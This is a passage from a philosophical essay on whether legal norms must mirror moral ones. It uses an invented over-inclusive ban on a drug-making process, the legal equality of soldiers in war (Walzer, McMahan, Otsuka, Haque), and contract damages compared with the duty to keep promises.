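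Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 makers are competent and 20 are not, and that each incompetent maker who uses the process injures ten patients a year. If only dangerous use is an offence, two of the 20 have enough doubts to stop. If any use is an offence but safe use is a defence, four of them stop. If any use is an offence and there is no such defence, 95 per cent of each group stop.

| Rule | Competent makers using the process | Incompetent makers using it | Patients injured each year |
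|---|---|---|---|
| No offence | 80 | 20 | 200 |
| Offence of dangerous use | 80 | 18 | 180 |
| Offence of any use, with a defence of safe use | 80 | 16 | 160 |
| Offence of any use, without that defence | 4 | 1 | 10 |

Compared with the offence of dangerous use, the full ban prevents 170 injuries a year. It also moves 93 makers to the older process, 76 of whom would have used the new one safely. If the older process costs each maker an extra €1 million a year, each injury prevented costs about €547,000. The health service in the measles example spends up to €2 million to prevent one death. By that standard, the full ban would be worthwhile if more than about 27 per cent of the injuries were fatal.

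If 99 makers were competent and only one was incompetent, the same calculation would give about €11 million per injury, and the ban would be hard to defend. Whether the law may stop a competent maker from using the process therefore depends on how many of her competitors are incompetent, which is not a fact about her.

### The mirror principle and the instrumental principle

According to the mirror principle, as Edwards and Yusari define it, each norm of criminal law should have a moral counterpart with the same content. Only moral wrongs should be offences, a demand that philosophers often call the wrongfulness constraint. Whatever morally justifies or excuses an offence should also be a defence in court. Someone is justified if she had good enough reason to act as she did, for example if she broke a window to rescue a child from a fire. She is excused if her reasons were not good enough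 but her conduct reveals no fault in her. A criminal law that met both demands would convict only people who deserve blame.

The full ban on the cheap process conflicts with this principle. A competent maker wrongs nobody by using the process, so her conduct should not be an offence, or she should at least have a defence. In the example, giving her the defence would lead to another 150 injuries a year.

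The instrumental principle holds that making something a crime should prevent moral wrongdoing or make it less serious. If repealing an offence would not lead to more wrongs or more serious ones, the legislature should repeal it. The wrongs prevented need not be the ones the offence names. A burglary law that left the burglary rate unchanged could still satisfy the principle by discouraging victims from taking revenge on suspected burglars. The full ban on the cheap process satisfies the principle because 17 fewer makers wrongfully endanger patients.

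The mirror principle is close to the strict version of the mirroring requirement, since both call for a moral norm with the same content as the legal one. But someone who accepts the mirror principle can allow exceptions for good enough reasons, while the mirroring requirement allows none. Edwards and Yusari know of no philosopher of criminal law who insists that every departure from the mirror principle is unjustified overall, though they admit that some writers' statements suggest this view. Cornford (2017) reports in *Rethinking the Wrongness Constraint on Criminalisation* that theorists almost unanimously accept that a legislature may criminalise conduct only if it is wrongful. The two reports are compatible if most of those theorists take "may" to allow for exceptions.

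### Wrong in itself, or wrong because prohibited

Lawyers have long distinguished acts that are wrong in themselves (*mala in se*) from acts that are wrong because the law prohibits them (*mala prohibita*). According to *The Moral Prerequisites of the Criminal Law* (Lee and Sarch, 2023), the second group originally consisted of offences that the king had in theory created and could therefore grant exemptions from. On the modern definition, an act is wrong in itself if it would be wrong regardless of the law. An act belongs to the second group if the law is an essential part of why it is wrong, assuming it is wrong at all.

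For example, traders in the United States commit a crime if they fail to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 to the tax authorities. Nobody would have thought this wrong without a system for detecting money laundering. Lying on a tax form is different because lying to officials is wrong in itself, and the form only creates a new way to do it.

The ban on the cheap process covers both incompetent makers, who endanger patients by using it, and competent makers, who do not. Endangering patients is wrong whatever the law says, but if a competent maker does wrong by using the process, it is only because of the ban. The ban is therefore over-inclusive, and it goes beyond specifying what morality leaves open. Morality leaves open which side of the road to drive on, but it already permits a competent maker to use the process, and she has good reason to, since it makes treating a serious disease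 cheaper.

Cornford argues that some over-inclusive offences are probably justified. His main example is the age of consent. A fixed age is easy to know and apply, deters exploitation better than a law defined in terms of exploitation would, and spares complainants from questions in court about their maturity. He adds that such a law is relatively fair to the people it restricts, because they can easily tell how to avoid breaking it.

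Other over-inclusive laws lack this last advantage. Section 57 of the United Kingdom's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to possess an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. Lee and Sarch imagine a mother who has a box of tools to give to her son, not knowing that he is planning an attack. She could face up to fifteen years in prison. She may try to prove that her purpose was innocent, but she may have little evidence. She cannot easily tell what the authorities will find suspicious, whereas a drug maker knows which process her factory uses.

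### Why convictions should be true

Many philosophers defend the mirror principle with the argument from censure. When a court convicts someone, it declares that she did wrong and deserves blame for it, which an ordinary bill or fee does not do. The state should not declare this unless it is true. It is true only if the offence is a moral wrong and the offender has no moral justification or excuse, so both halves of the mirror principle follow.

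Duff relies on this argument in *Towards a Modest Legal Moralism* and says that criminal law inflicts "not just penalties, but punishments". False censure also harms the offender by inviting other people to resent her and leaving her with a criminal record that employers may hold against her. Cornford quotes the criminal law theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, who call misdirected condemnation "moral defamation" and warn that it weakens the criminal law's power to condemn. Cornford accepts that it could do so but thinks the evidence is uncertain.

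In the example, five makers break the full ban. If prosecutors caught all of them, four of the five convictions would condemn someone who had endangered nobody.

Two accounts of what criminal law is for support the same conclusion. The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks its function is to do retributive justice by giving wrongdoers the punishment they deserve, and a competent maker has done nothing to deserve punishment. Duff thinks a criminal trial calls people to account for wrongs that concern the whole community. The court accuses the defendant and lets her justify or excuse what she did. A competent maker could answer that her process is safe, but under the full ban the court would have to convict her even if it believed her.

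Douglas Husak, who thinks the United States has far too much criminal law, proposed a longer set of limits, which John Gardner (2008) discusses in his review of *Overcriminalization*. Husak derives four of them from commitments he finds within criminal law. An offence must aim at a nontrivial harm or evil, the conduct must be wrongful, the punishment must be deserved, and the burden of proof lies on those who want to criminalise. The other three limits need a separate defence. The law must serve a substantial state interest, directly advance it, and go no further than necessary. The full ban meets these three, since the narrower offence would leave 180 patients injured each year. But when the defendant is a competent maker, the ban seems to fail the requirements of wrongful conduct and deserved punishment.

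These arguments give a strong reason against convicting competent makers, but they do not show that nothing could outweigh it. Cornford points out that if it were always impermissible to expose innocent people to condemnation and punishment, no criminal law would be permissible. Innocent people sometimes plead guilty, juries reach false verdicts on convincing evidence, and any general definition of a crime tends to catch some harmless conduct. Segev (2020), in *Moral Innocence and the Criminal Law*, suggests that the rule against using criminal law on the innocent may appeal to people partly because they confuse different ideas. "Innocent" could describe both someone who never committed the act and a competent manufacturer who knowingly broke a clear rule that she could have followed for €1 million a year, but convicting the first is a worse injustice.

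Judges could reduce the injustice when they pass sentence. Matravers (2025), in *Nuance and Morality in the Criminal Law*, finds a puzzle in cases where the seriousness of a crime does not match the culpability of the individual offender. English courts can sometimes respond with an absolute discharge, which leaves the offender guilty but unpunished, and the conviction does not count for most later purposes. But if courts regularly discharged makers who had used the process safely, incompetent makers would hear of it and expect the same treatment. The discharge would then have much the same effect as a defence of safe use.

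### Whether a justified ban makes the act wrong

Gardner thinks that the wrongfulness constraint is "no constraint" because it excludes nothing. In his view, every legal duty purports to be a moral duty, and it is one whenever the law imposing it is morally acceptable. If the ban on the cheap process is acceptable, then a competent maker does wrong by breaking it, and the constraint is satisfied. If the ban is unacceptable, the legislature has reason not to pass it even without the constraint.

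If Gardner is right, every justified legal duty creates a matching moral duty. The mirroring requirement is then trivial unless it excludes moral duties created by the law, as the strict version does. Gardner recognises that someone could require every crime to be wrong apart from the law, but he replies that this stronger constraint would need its own defence, since criminal law is not committed to it.

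Edwards and Yusari call Gardner's principle "justification in, duty out", and they argue that it fails for the competent maker. The reason for including her in the ban is that if the law permitted her to use the process, incompetent makers would assume that the permission covered them too and would use it. This gives the legislature a reason to refuse her permission, but it gives her no reason to avoid the process, because the wording of the law deters the incompetent makers, and that wording stays the same whether or not she obeys.

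She would have a reason to comply if breaking the law set an example that others followed, or if complying helped her meet her own moral duties better, as on Raz's account of authority. But she could use the process without anyone knowing, and her drugs are already safe.

The maker might have other reasons to comply. Breaking a just law may weaken the legal system or other people's confidence in it. Cornford accepts that these are real reasons but denies that they always apply or are always strong enough. One undetected breach would probably do little damage. Competitors could fairly complain that the maker saves €1 million a year that they give up to obey the law. This complaint resembles the objection to tax evasion, but it does not arise if nobody else makes her drug.

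The best reply on Gardner's behalf is that the competent maker may not know she is competent. All 100 makers believe they are competent, and 20 are mistaken. A maker with no further evidence should put her chance of being dangerous at one in five, which means two expected injuries a year in return for a saving of €1 million. Going ahead would be reckless, even if her drugs turned out to be safe. This reply doesn't apply to a maker with years of test results showing her products are clean, and one such maker is enough to refute Gardner's general claim.

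Duff offers a different account of how the competent maker's conduct could be wrong. He thinks conduct must be wrong before the criminal law covers it, but it need not be wrong before other laws do. A health ministry could first forbid the process by an ordinary regulation. If the regulation served the common good without burdening people unreasonably, they would have a civic duty to follow it. Breaking it would then be wrong, and the legislature could make the breach a crime.

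Duff tests this proposal on an example from Victor Tadros, another philosopher of criminal law. In a town where many people carry knives, it may be permissible to carry one for self-defence. Suppose only a criminal ban would persuade enough people to leave their knives at home, and carrying one would no longer be necessary once they did. Tadros concludes that carrying a knife becomes wrong only once the legislature makes it a crime. Duff replies that an ordinary regulation would already make it presumptively wrong. The crime would also include a defence for people who reasonably believed they needed a knife, so it would cover only those who carried one without such a reason.

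Duff cannot use the second part of this reply for the drug makers, because a defence of safe use would defeat the purpose of the ban. He could still say that the competent maker breaches her civic duty when she ignores a reasonable regulation. But disobeying a regulation is a much smaller wrong than endangering patients, and the same conviction would condemn both her and an incompetent maker. Sarch and Bero, in *The Problem of Over-Inclusive Offenses* (2020), approve of Duff's wish to avoid undue harshness, but suggest that where the law cannot avoid such harshness, we should perhaps acknowledge it instead of explaining it away.

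The full ban therefore fails the strict version of the mirroring requirement but meets the grounding version, because there would be no case for the ban without the moral duty not to endanger patients. The competent maker already fulfils this duty, so the justification for burdening her is the risk that other people will breach it. The grounding version therefore does not protect people who already comply with the moral norm behind a law.

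### Licensing

A competent maker with good evidence that her process is safe could show it to the state. Andrew Simester therefore proposes a licensing scheme under which the legislature would forbid the process only to people without a licence. Edwards and Yusari discuss this proposal, which appears in his *Fundamentals of Criminal Law* (2021). A competent maker could then either get a licence or claim to be an exception. Testing that claim would burden other people, so Simester thinks she has a moral duty to get the licence, and it would then be wrong even for her to use the process without one.

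Suppose inspectors pass 72 of the 80 competent makers and one of the 20 incompetent ones, and 95 per cent of the makers they refuse obey the law. About two incompetent makers would then use the process, one with a licence and one without, and they would injure 20 patients a year, ten more than under the full ban. But 69 more makers could use the cheap process. If the inspectorate cost €8 million a year, the scheme would save €61 million overall, or about €6 million for each additional injury. By the health service's standard, licensing is better than the ban.

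Edwards and Yusari give two answers to Simester. First, licensing schemes cost money to set up and run, and they create new opportunities for exploitation and abuse, so a legislature may be justified in preferring the full ban. This is a good answer where the industry is small. With ten makers in the same proportions, licensing would save less than €7 million, which would not cover an inspectorate that still cost €8 million. The ban would then be cheaper and safer, and the problem of the competent maker would return.

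Their second answer is that a competent maker could use the process in secret. She would make no claims for others to test and would not encourage anyone to copy her, so a duty to avoid burdensome claims would not require her to get a licence. Lee and Sarch describe a similar case in which Rhea, a chemist with decades of experience who dislikes paperwork, disposes of a company's hazardous waste without the permit that American law requires. Her methods exceed industry standards, yet she risks up to five years in prison.

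The second answer is less convincing, because patients and neighbours have an interest in knowing that someone has checked. They cannot examine the factory or the waste themselves, and an incompetent operator would be just as confident as Rhea. Plausibly, anyone whose work would be dangerous if done badly owes the people at risk reasonable assurance that she does it well. If so, Rhea breaches this duty even though her waste harms nobody, and a licensing law specifies how to fulfil it. The same duty could not justify a complete ban, because a ban would forbid a competent maker to use the process no matter how much assurance she gave.

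### Criminal law's own purposes

Moore, Duff and Husak all accept that a legislature can sometimes be justified overall in departing from the mirror principle. Edwards and Yusari read them as holding that the justification must then come from outside criminal law's own purposes. A hospital may be right to use a ward as a flood shelter, but sheltering people does not make it a good hospital. On this view, a state might likewise be right to convict a competent maker even though the conviction is a failure of criminal law. Edwards and Yusari disagree, because they count preventing wrongdoing among the reasons for having criminal law.

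They ask us to imagine a society in which criminal law deters every crime, so there is nobody to put on trial or punish. This society's criminal law could hardly be more successful. Yet if the only purpose of criminal law were to respond to wrongdoing, it would be achieving nothing, and there would be a case for abolishing it to save money.

One could object that a practice may have good effects that are not part of its purpose. If basketball reduced violent crime, cities would have a reason to encourage it, but that would not explain the game's rules. Moore claims that retribution alone explains the doctrines of English and American criminal law. Edwards and Yusari reply by citing English rules that seem to depend on prevention. For example, when judges decide whether an offence requires any guilty state of mind, they consider, among other things, whether strict liability would make people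 more vigilant.

The law of defences contains closer parallels to the drug makers, because it withholds defences from some people who morally deserve them to stop others from misusing them. If a kidnapper tells his victim he will kill her in a week, and her only chance of escape is to kill him when he brings her food, she morally need not wait for the final attack. English law still denies her a defence, because it allows self-defence only against an imminent threat. This rule helps prevent killings that would turn out to be unnecessary. English law also gives no defence to a homeless family who shelter in an empty building in midwinter and burn some furniture to keep warm. The English judge Lord Denning said that allowing necessity as a defence "would open a door which no man could shut", since other people would imagine or invent a need.

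These examples show that English law often departs from the mirror principle for the sake of prevention. They are weaker evidence about criminal law's own purposes, because Moore could say that such rules are compromises between those purposes and other aims of government. The thought experiment about a society without crime is more persuasive, since it doesn't depend on which rules a country has adopted.

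Edwards and Yusari add that the argument from censure cannot justify an offence that prevents no wrongs, because it gives legislatures a reason to avoid condemning people falsely but no reason to create any offence. Both sides agree that a state can be justified overall in having a criminal offence with no moral counterpart, and this matters more for the mirroring requirement than where the justification lies. Edwards and Yusari say that their question does not determine which criminal laws a state should have.

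### Civil penalties and licences

A legislature that wanted to avoid condemning competent makers could enforce the full ban with a civil penalty. Suppose anyone who used the process had to pay €2 million a year, twice what the process saves. The penalty would discourage use of the process without condemning the user as blameworthy, so the argument from censure would not apply. It also does not apply to an ordinary refusal of a licence, which means only that the applicant has not met the conditions.

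This solution may reduce compliance. If 85 per cent of makers obeyed instead of 95, three incompetent makers would use the process and injure 30 patients a year. Avoiding four false condemnations would then result in 20 additional injuries. The difference might be smaller for companies that care mainly about money, and the legislature could raise the penalty. But as in Tadros's knife example, sometimes only the threat of a criminal conviction changes enough people's behaviour.

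A severe penalty is not necessarily a criminal punishment. The legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner argued that proceedings for anti-social behaviour orders, a type of British civil order, were really criminal because the orders had severe consequences for the people subjected to them. Gardner rejected this test because it would make any policy that attaches a disadvantage to what people do, including a tax on alcohol, begin to look punitive. The argument from censure depends on what officials declare. If a regulator imposes a civil penalty and announces that a company recklessly endangered patients, it has condemned the company, and the announcement should be true.

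Coercion needs a justification even when nobody is condemned. For Cornford, a separate objection to criminalising harmless conduct is that the law uses threats to make people give up something they are morally free to do. A €2 million penalty does this too, but it leaves the maker free and her reputation intact, so a smaller benefit to patients could justify it.

Replacing crimes with civil penalties can also remove protections from the accused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* lists rights that defendants typically have in criminal proceedings, including confidential access to a lawyer, the privilege against self-incrimination, and trial before an independent court that presumes them innocent. Horder's *Bureaucratic 'Criminal' Law* defends using criminal law for regulation, including for less serious wrongs and failures to act. A legislature that prefers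 civil penalties may need to add similar protections, especially if the penalty is large enough to close a business.

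## Equal legal rights for soldiers on both sides of a war

The full ban on the cheap drug process punishes some people who endangered nobody. The laws of war do the opposite by shielding people from punishment for killings that may have been seriously wrong. Suppose one country invades another to seize its oilfields. An invading soldier shoots and kills a sentry guarding a bridge in the invaded country, and a week later the defenders capture the soldier. They may hold him until the war ends, but they may not try him for killing the sentry. The same rule would have protected the sentry if he had fired first and the invaders had later captured him.

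### The soldier's legal privilege

Article 43 of the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Protocol I) gives members of the armed forces, except medical staff and chaplains, "the right to participate directly in hostilities". Bosch (2014) explains in *The International Humanitarian Law Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* that combatants are authorised to fight and are immune from prosecution for doing so. Under the preamble, the Protocol's protections apply whatever cause each side is fighting for. Lazar, in *The Morality and Law of War*, cites the preamble in support of the legal equality of combatants, which gives soldiers the same permissions and prohibitions whether or not their cause is just.

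The privilege has limits. Soldiers may attack only military objectives, and a soldier who murders prisoners can stand trial for it. Article 44, which Macak and Schmitt (2018) discuss in *Enemy-Controlled Battlespace*, requires soldiers to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack. Political leaders may have to answer for starting an unjust war, as Greaves (2016) notes in *Global consequentialism and the morality and laws of war*. The privilege does not extend to civil wars. According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the law of civil wars does not explicitly refer to combatants, mainly because states do not want to give anyone a right to fight.

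This legal norm is a permission, so its moral counterpart would be a moral permission for the same people to do the same things. One could doubt that permissions need a counterpart, since the law lets people lie to their friends and nobody concludes that such lies are morally acceptable or that the law is unjustified. But the laws of war also take away a country's power to prosecute enemy soldiers. Shooting the sentry would ordinarily be murder under his country's criminal law, so his family could reasonably ask what justifies the invader's immunity.

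### Walzer's moral equality of soldiers

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the book that did most to revive philosophical interest in the subject, Michael Walzer argues that soldiers on both sides are moral equals with "an equal right to kill". He separates the question of whether a war is just from the question of whether soldiers fight it justly. On his view, an invader who attacks only enemy soldiers and treats prisoners well does nothing wrong merely by taking part.

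Walzer's main reason for treating both sides equally is that everyone starts with a right not to be attacked, but people lose it if they bear arms effectively, because they then endanger others. The invader and the sentry endanger each other, so each may kill the other. Civilians and prisoners endanger nobody, so they keep the right. He also says that soldiers are not responsible for the war itself, since their governments use every available means of coercion and persuasion to make them fight.

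If Walzer is right, the legal privilege satisfies the strict version of the mirroring requirement, because soldiers on both sides would be morally permitted to kill one another even if no state had ever signed a treaty about it.

### McMahan's argument against moral equality

The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, rejects this view. Applied to the sentry, his argument runs as follows:

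1. A person has a right not to be killed, and keeps it unless she gives it up or does something to forfeit it.
2. Nobody forfeits this right by justifiably defending herself or other innocent people against an unjust attack.
3. The sentry has done nothing except defend his country against an unjust attack.
4. So the sentry still has his right not to be killed.
5. It is normally wrong to kill someone who has this right, even for a good cause, and the invader's cause is bad.
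6. So the invader does wrong by killing the sentry, even if he obeys every law of war.

Walzer has to deny step 2, at least in war, though it is very hard to deny outside war. *Licensed to Kill* (Otsuka 2011) quotes McMahan's example of a murderer who is killing innocent people when a police officer takes aim to stop him. If the murderer shoots the officer in self-defence, he commits another murder. Walzer himself says much the same about a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for his gun, so he needs to explain why war is different.

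Posing a danger also fails to explain why soldiers may be attacked at the start of many wars. If an invasion begins with a surprise attack on soldiers asleep in their barracks, those soldiers are not threatening anyone. One could reply that they would fight if somebody attacked their country, but so would many civilians, and McMahan points out that this reply would erase the distinction between soldiers and civilians.

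Walzer suggests that some soldiers consent to the risks of war, as boxers consent to being hit. McMahan responds in *Laws of War* with the example of a young Polish man who joins the army when he learns that the Nazis have invaded. It would be absurd to say that by enlisting he agrees to let them kill him. He wears a uniform because he accepts a convention that draws fire away from civilians. Even if he did consent, the invasion would still wrong the people whose country the Nazis meant to conquer.

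Walzer appeals to "shared servitude" to argue that soldiers who fight unwillingly are moral equals. McMahan, in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants*, grants that Roman gladiators may have been permitted to try to kill each other, since their masters would execute both if they refused to fight. But few soldiers are in that position. A threat to an invading soldier's life can excuse him for killing a sentry, but it does not give him the right to do so.

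A more serious defence of moral equality is that armies depend on soldiers following orders without judging each one for themselves, just as a jailer should not release a prisoner whenever he doubts the verdict. McMahan replies that the jailer can defer to the court because its procedures make it more reliable than he is, but governments have no comparable procedure for deciding whether a war is just. He also doubts that soldiers' refusals do much damage. Groups of Israeli soldiers refused to serve in Lebanon in 1982 and in the occupied territories twenty years later, with no apparent loss in the army's ability to fight a defensive war.

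An invading soldier may sincerely believe his country is in the right. McMahan thinks this belief is seldom reasonable, because someone about to kill strangers needs much better evidence than his government's word. Lang (2011), in *Excuses for the Moral Equality of Combatants*, is more sympathetic. He imagines a man whose employer recovers stolen goods but, through error or corruption, sometimes sends him to commit a robbery. On one such job, which he would have refused had he known, the man meets an armed guard. Lang thinks he may have an excuse for shooting the guard, though no justification. Many soldiers are probably in a similar position. But an excuse is not a permission, so Lang's argument does not show that these soldiers have a moral permission to match their legal privilege to fight.

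### Why McMahan accepts the equal legal rule

McMahan nevertheless thinks the law should, for now, give the invader and the sentry the same privilege. He distinguishes the "deep" morality of war, which concerns what individuals may do to one another, from the laws of war, which states should choose taking their consequences into account.

His main argument is that the law has to work for people who wrongly believe they are in the right. Most soldiers on both sides think their cause is just, and governments with an unjust cause claim that it is just. While the war lasts, no authority can correct them. If a treaty allowed only soldiers with a just cause to do something, soldiers on both sides would do it. The drug makers raised the same problem, but there the legislature could resort to an over-inclusive ban. A treaty that banned all fighting would also forbid the sentry to defend his country.

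Whether the law should give both sides a permission depends on how badly the just side needs it. Defenders cannot repel an invasion without killing enemy soldiers, and invaders would ignore a rule that denied this permission only to them, so the law should let both sides kill enemy soldiers. Defenders can usually fight well without deliberately killing civilians, and a permission to kill even a few guilty civilians would be dangerous if invaders had it too. The law should therefore forbid both sides from deliberately killing civilians.

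The prohibition on attacking civilians also lacks an exact moral counterpart if McMahan is right. His example is the executives of the United Fruit Company, who persuaded the American government to organise a coup in Guatemala in 1954 so that the company could recover land. They were at least as responsible for the killing as the soldiers who carried it out. McMahan thinks attacking them could have been permissible if it would have stopped the coup as effectively as attacking soldiers. The law should still prohibit such attacks, because soldiers would use any exception far more often than it applied.

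Giving both sides permission to fight leaves open whether the defenders should punish the invading soldiers afterwards. McMahan offers three reasons against it. No country or international body could give a fair trial to every member of an army. The winners would declare their own war just and could take revenge on the losers and call it punishment. Finally, soldiers who expected prison might refuse to surrender.

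Some invented figures illustrate the last of these reasons. The defenders have surrounded 1,000 invaders. If prisoners go home after the war, 900 surrender, and the other 100 kill 20 defenders before they lose. If prisoners face ten years in prison, only 500 surrender, and the 500 who fight on kill 100 defenders. With punishment, 80 more defenders would die, unless the threat of it had kept enough people from joining the invasion. It probably would not have, because people who believe in their cause and expect to win do not expect the enemy to put them on trial.

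Civilians would also be at greater risk. If the invader already faces a life sentence for shooting the sentry, the law can threaten him with little more for killing a farmer who saw him do it. According to Lang, Walzer argued that if killing an enemy soldier were simply murder, it would be morally no different from killing a civilian, and there would be no basis for rules of fighting. Lang rightly replies that killing civilians can be worse even if killing soldiers is also wrong. But courts can reflect that difference only if they can impose a heavier sentence for killing civilians, which is a good reason not to treat every killing by an invader as murder.

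Greaves gives another reason not to write McMahan's moral principles into law. Soldiers can rarely be sure which side is just or how responsible a particular enemy is. If they may kill only people who have forfeited their rights, nearly every attack in a real war might be impermissible. A treaty with the same rule would then outlaw those attacks, and armies would disregard it.

McMahan recognises an uncomfortable consequence of his position. If an invader who kills a sentry commits murder, the law permits a form of murder to prevent bad results. He answers that permitting a wrong by law is quite different from committing one. The lawmaker kills nobody and creates conditions in which people violate fewer rights. He admits that more needs to be said about this.

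On McMahan's view, the privilege fails the strict version because the invader has no moral permission to match his legal one. It does meet the grounding version, because the case for the rule depends on innocent people's right not to be killed. Without that right, there would be much less reason to prefer a law under which fewer of them die. The sentry has the same right, but the law gives him no remedy when the invader violates it, because a remedy would lead to more violations of other people's rights. A law can therefore meet the grounding version and still deny redress to some victims of the wrong it aims to prevent.

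### Whether a justified licence changes the morality of killing

Otsuka thinks McMahan cannot separate law from morality so sharply. He argues that if the legal permission is morally justified, the invader kills under a legitimate licence, unlike the murderer facing the police officer. Otsuka asks why the Allies should not have tried ordinary German soldiers who had obeyed the laws of war for homicide after the Second World War. McMahan's reasons against such trials are mostly practical, so Otsuka supposes that the trials would have been fair and would have deterred later aggression without prolonging any war. He expects that most people would still think it wrong to punish those soldiers, and his explanation is that the soldiers acted within a justified legal licence.

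The example is persuasive, but it may show less than Otsuka wants. Much of the case for the licence rests on practical problems that he has assumed away. Without those problems, a better law might have denied German soldiers the licence from the start. The remaining reason to honour it is that they fought under a law that protected them from prosecution. Removing that protection afterwards would be unfair, but this unfairness does not make the killings permissible.

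Otsuka accepts much of this. He thinks soldiers on both sides have an equal moral right to kill only in the sense that others have a duty not to punish them for it. A German conscript who realised his side's war was unjust would still have done wrong by fighting on, and his comrades who failed to realise it also did wrong. The lawmaker's reason for the rule need not be a reason for the person it covers, as with the competent drug maker. States give the invader permission because withholding it would be useless or harmful, and this gives him no reason to shoot the sentry.

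Otsuka's limited right does not satisfy the strict version either. The duty not to punish soldiers matches their legal immunity, but on his account that duty exists because the law granted them a justified licence, so it depends on the law.

The conscript can also act morally without breaking the laws of war, because they permit him to fight but do not require him to. His own country's conscription law may require it, but that law needs its own justification, which the equal privilege to fight does not provide.

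### Shue and Waldron on deep morality

The philosopher Henry Shue, a critic of McMahan, doubts that war has a deeper morality that could differ from the best laws. Greaves quotes his claim that "one morally ought to obey the morally best laws". Shue thinks that the same moral considerations, such as concern for well-being and opposition to cruelty, lead to different standards in different settings. They support a ban on nearly all killing in ordinary life, but in war, where killing is going to happen, they support rules about whom soldiers may kill. On this view, McMahan mistakenly applies peacetime standards to war.

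Dill and Shue argue in *Limiting the Killing in War* that basic features of war make it impossible to assess each individual's conduct fully. They would regulate fighting by military necessity. They accept that this departs from individual rights but argue that it is morally better than either Walzer's or McMahan's approach.

Shue's view seems to leave the sentry with no complaint against the invader that he could not also make against a soldier with a just cause. Greaves, who approaches the dispute as a global consequentialist and so evaluates laws, acts and habits of decision alike by their consequences, identifies another problem. The best moral rules for a soldier could differ from the best laws, because rules for courts have to be public and enforceable, whereas a conscientious person can follow a rule that no court could apply. But she also thinks McMahan exaggerates the gap, because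 fear and ignorance make individual judgment a poor guide for soldiers as well as a poor basis for law.

On Shue's view, a moral norm matches the legal privilege, but he derives that norm from what the best law would permit, so it is not the prior norm that the strict version requires. Whether the rule meets the grounding version depends on which of his starting considerations supports it. If the case for the rule depends on opposition to cruelty, which is plausibly a duty, the rule meets that version. If the case depends only on well-being, the rule does not, because it rests on a good and not on an obligation.

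The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2018), in *Deep Morality and the Laws of War*, is more concerned about how philosophical criticism affects the law. The laws of war must be usable amid fear, confusion and violence, and they contain technicalities that are hard to understand in philosophical terms. They are also fragile, and criticism may weaken them without replacing them with anything effective. The warning is reasonable, but it concerns how people should discuss these laws and does not show that McMahan is wrong about the sentry.

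Elsewhere, Waldron defends the ban on attacking civilians even if some civilians turn out to have no moral right against attack. He thinks only an appeal to consequences could justify letting soldiers kill enemies who pose no threat, such as cooks or men asleep in a tent. If the only case for this permission is that war is less terrible with it than with any workable alternative, the permission satisfies neither version of the requirement. A defender of the grounding version could reply that states have a duty to make war less terrible when they can. That may be true, but it is a duty to achieve a goal, and most of the argument for this rule would still be about which rule best achieves it.

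### Haque's instrumental account

Adil Haque, a legal scholar, gives moral duties a more direct role. He argues that the laws of war should help soldiers conform to the morality of war. A soldier under fire has little time to work out who has forfeited which rights, and he will probably fulfil his moral duties better by following the law than by relying on intuition. As in Raz's account of authority, the law has authority over him because it helps him in this way. Haque can therefore agree with McMahan about deep morality but reject the idea that good laws of war are just devices for reducing harm.

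This reasoning works well for prohibitions. An invader who follows the rule against attacking civilians will commit fewer wrongs than one who decides for himself which civilians are guilty. The reasoning also helps explain why the law does not protect military cooks or sleeping soldiers from attack. A defender who had to establish that each enemy was dangerous before firing would often judge wrongly, and he or the people he was protecting could die as a result.

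The equal privilege to fight is harder for Haque to explain, because an invading soldier would conform to morality best by going home. A law that gave him a right to fight would be poor moral guidance. Haque's account fits better with a rule that only exempts him from punishment. *Reduced Legal Equality of Combatants in War* defends such a rule, arguing on moral grounds for immunity from prosecution without claiming that soldiers are moral equals. Article 43 goes further than this argument requires by calling the privilege a "right".

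Haque's view does not meet the strict version, since he accepts that the law may properly forbid attacks on people who have no moral right not to be attacked. But it meets the grounding version more clearly than McMahan's does. Haque justifies the law by the duties each soldier already has, whereas McMahan's case for the invader's immunity depends mostly on how other people would behave without it.

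### A court that could judge wars

McMahan defends legal equality only under present conditions. He proposes a neutral international court that would apply a detailed law on when states may go to war, ideally before the fighting starts. Soldiers could then use its rulings as guidance, and the invading soldier could no longer say that nobody had the authority to tell him his war was unjust. The law might eventually treat him and the sentry differently.

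Such a court would need more than neutrality. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and Russia did not comply. The order was provisional and did not decide whether the invasion was an act of aggression, but Russia's noncompliance suggests that a ruling may achieve little when the government that loses the case controls what its soldiers hear.

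A court that every soldier trusted could remove honest disagreement about which side was just, and with it much of the danger of victor's justice. But trying hundreds of thousands of people would still be impractical, and surrounded soldiers would still be less willing to surrender if they expected prison. More modestly, the court's rulings could protect those who refuse to fight. If the court had declared the invasion unlawful, a conscript who refused to join it could have a legal defence against his own government, while soldiers who did fight would keep their immunity and their reason to surrender.

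## Breach of contract and the duty to keep promises

The laws of war spare an invading soldier from prosecution largely because punishing him would lead to more deaths. Contract law is also lenient towards people who do something morality forbids, but no lives depend on that leniency. Hardly anyone doubts that people should keep their promises, and American law defines a contract as a promise that courts will enforce. Yet common-law courts usually let a person who breaks a contract pay money instead of doing what they promised. Judges in England, the United States and many other countries have developed the common law case by case.

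### What the court awards and what the promise requires

Suppose a timber merchant agrees to sell a furniture maker a load of oak for €100, payable on delivery, and the oak is worth €120 to her. If he fails to deliver, she can recover €20. Lawyers call this expectation damages, because it puts her in as good a position as if he had kept the contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* (2015) contrasts this with tort law, which deals with wrongs such as negligent injury and tries to restore victims to the position they were in before the wrong. If the furniture maker had spent €3 preparing her workshop, a tort-like rule would give her only the €3.

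In *The Divergence of Contract and Promise*, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin (2007) compares these rules with the morality of promising. She points out that someone who promises to do something is morally expected to do it. Offering its value in money isn't enough unless the other person agrees, or performance has become impossible or very difficult. But courts seldom order a seller to deliver (a remedy called specific performance) unless the goods are unique or the buyer cannot find a substitute. Even if the merchant announces a week early that he will not deliver, a court is unlikely to make him.

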